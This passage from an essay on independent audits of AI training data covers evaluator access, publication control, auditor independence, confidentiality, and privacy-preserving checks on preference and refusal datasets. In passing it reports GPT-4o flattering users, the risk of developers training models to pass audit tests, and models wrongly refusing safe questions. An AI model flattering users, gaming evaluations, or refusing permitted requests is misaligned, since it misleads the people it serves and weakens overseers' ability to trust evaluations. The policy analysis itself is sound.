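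But both companies published their findings after the models had reached users, and each decided how much to reveal. Anthropic still hasn't described the training tasks it dropped. Brundage and colleagues describe this as companies "checking their own homework" and point to its poor record in other industries. A fairer judgment is that internal reviews are necessary but can't settle a dispute about the company that wrote them.

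The leading developers now seem to accept something like this. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied with conditions in an open letter, which the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the coalition asked that evaluators get the same systems, data and tools as an internal assessor, along with access to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's staff read transcripts from the training of Opus 4.8, so equal access would presumably include those.

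The main dispute is now over publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. If a company can remove a finding, the public must still rely on the company.

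Outside auditors may not be neutral either. Anthropic and OpenAI have been choosing who reviews them. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the two companies and Google have also discussed creating an industry standards body. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. An evaluator who cares mainly about catastrophes might not think to check how a preference dataset treats dialect.

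Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their finances and wait before moving between auditing and industry. The Forum's letter asks each company to admit evaluators with different perspectives and specialities, which would do more to reduce blind spots. Goyal and colleagues describe the underlying choice as between a few embedded evaluators who see a lot and a larger group of outsiders who see less but are more independent.

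### The costs of confidential access

Developers fear that evaluators will pass company methods to rivals. According to Reuters, the parties have discussed having company staff watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. But having staff watch could weaken an audit. Brundage and colleagues want to stop companies from observing the tests, because companies could then train their models to pass them.

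Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater danger, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. They concede that a company may have less leverage over an auditor than over its own staff unless the law provides some. Secrecy is also less complete than it looks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with ordinary query access extracted training data and trained copies of a model on its outputs. But a batch of expert preference pairs would still save a rival time and money.

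The difficult disputes will be about information that is commercially valuable and also helps explain a model's behaviour. The weight OpenAI gave to user ratings, for example, might help a competitor, but it is also central to explaining why GPT-4o flattered people. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions. Tech Policy Press adds that developers became more secretive partly to avoid legal liability, so a company may call something a trade secret when it actually fears a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation. If a company still refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

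The cost of an audit is modest by the industry's standards. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, about the price of one of the smaller labelling contracts that Lambert describes. The second level might cost $1 million or more, and the highest two levels might cost several million dollars a year.

Law firms and accountants have long used locked rooms and confidentiality agreements, which is good reason to think these would work for training data. The technical safeguards are less proven. One tool, PySyft, lets an auditor and a developer run a test inside protected hardware without exposing their secrets to each other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

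### A preference set made from private conversations

Suppose a developer builds preference pairs from its users' chats. Each record contains a user's messages, perhaps about an illness or a failing marriage, and two replies, one of which the user preferred. An auditor suspects that the data rewards flattery. Neither the developer nor the auditor can waive the users' privacy, and deleting names may not protect them, because a job, a town and a diagnosis can together identify someone.

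Cen and Alur note that EU regulators who handle personal data must respect "necessity" and "proportionality". Much of the audit would fit those principles because it doesn't require anyone to read a conversation. The auditor could send the developer a program that marks which reply in each pair agrees more with the user and returns only a total. If the more agreeable reply won 64 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula would put it roughly 0.6 points ahead in the reward model. If the auditor also knew the weight given to that reward in training, they would have a good idea of how hard training pushed towards agreement.

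Totals can also reveal information about individuals. If 41 conversations mention a rare disease, and 40 do when the program excludes a particular town, the auditor has learned something about one person there. The system would need to withhold small counts or add a little random error to each result.

A program also counts only what someone has thought to count, so a person may still have to read a sample. The developer could ask users for permission, though the users who agree may not be representative. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI model could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. That would protect users better, but the auditor would have to rely on the summary being complete.

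Labellers also need protection, but auditors have good reasons to ask who they are and how the company treats them. Casper and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour for distressing work. Replacing each name with a code would let an auditor see whether one person's choices were unusual without learning that person's identity. The company could report ages and nationalities only as totals.

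Privacy can also be a reason to let auditors in. Chen and colleagues designed an outside test to catch providers that break a promise not to train on customers' documents. The test misses many of these providers and works only if the auditor has planted marked documents beforehand. An auditor with access to the training files could search them for the customer's documents. Inspection therefore seems justified even where privacy is a concern, mostly through programs that return totals, but publishing the data does not.

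### A refusal set that lists dangerous requests

Now suppose the data consists of 20,000 requests that a model should refuse, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Each record pairs a refusal, marked as chosen, with a rejected answer that complies. Some of the rejected answers may contain working instructions. The requests alone are also sensitive, because an attacker with the full list could look for dangerous questions that the developer missed.

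This is a strong reason not to publish everything. Casper and colleagues already allowed for it in their 2023 disclosure list, where they wrote that companies can often describe safety measures without harmful detail and can disclose such detail privately to auditors when it is needed.

Auditors could do part of this work without the records by asking the model questions and seeing which it refuses, including safe ones such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. The records would help them find out whether a wrongful refusal came from a record that labeled the question dangerous or from the model applying a rule too broadly. They need only the requests and labels for that, so the developer could black out the rejected answers. If someone had to check whether those answers were dangerous, a small group of specialists could read them on site. Brundage and colleagues point out that export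 controls may restrict which nationalities can see some of this material.

Letting the developer decide what counts as dangerous is a problem in itself, because the developer could seal requests about a politician or a historical massacre in the same file as those about pathogens, and most auditors would never see them. A specialist from outside the company could read a random sample of the file and report only how many requests belonged there. If all 300 requests in a sample were dangerous, the share of the whole file that wasn't would probably be below 1 per cent. In a file of 20,000, that could still be nearly 200 requests.
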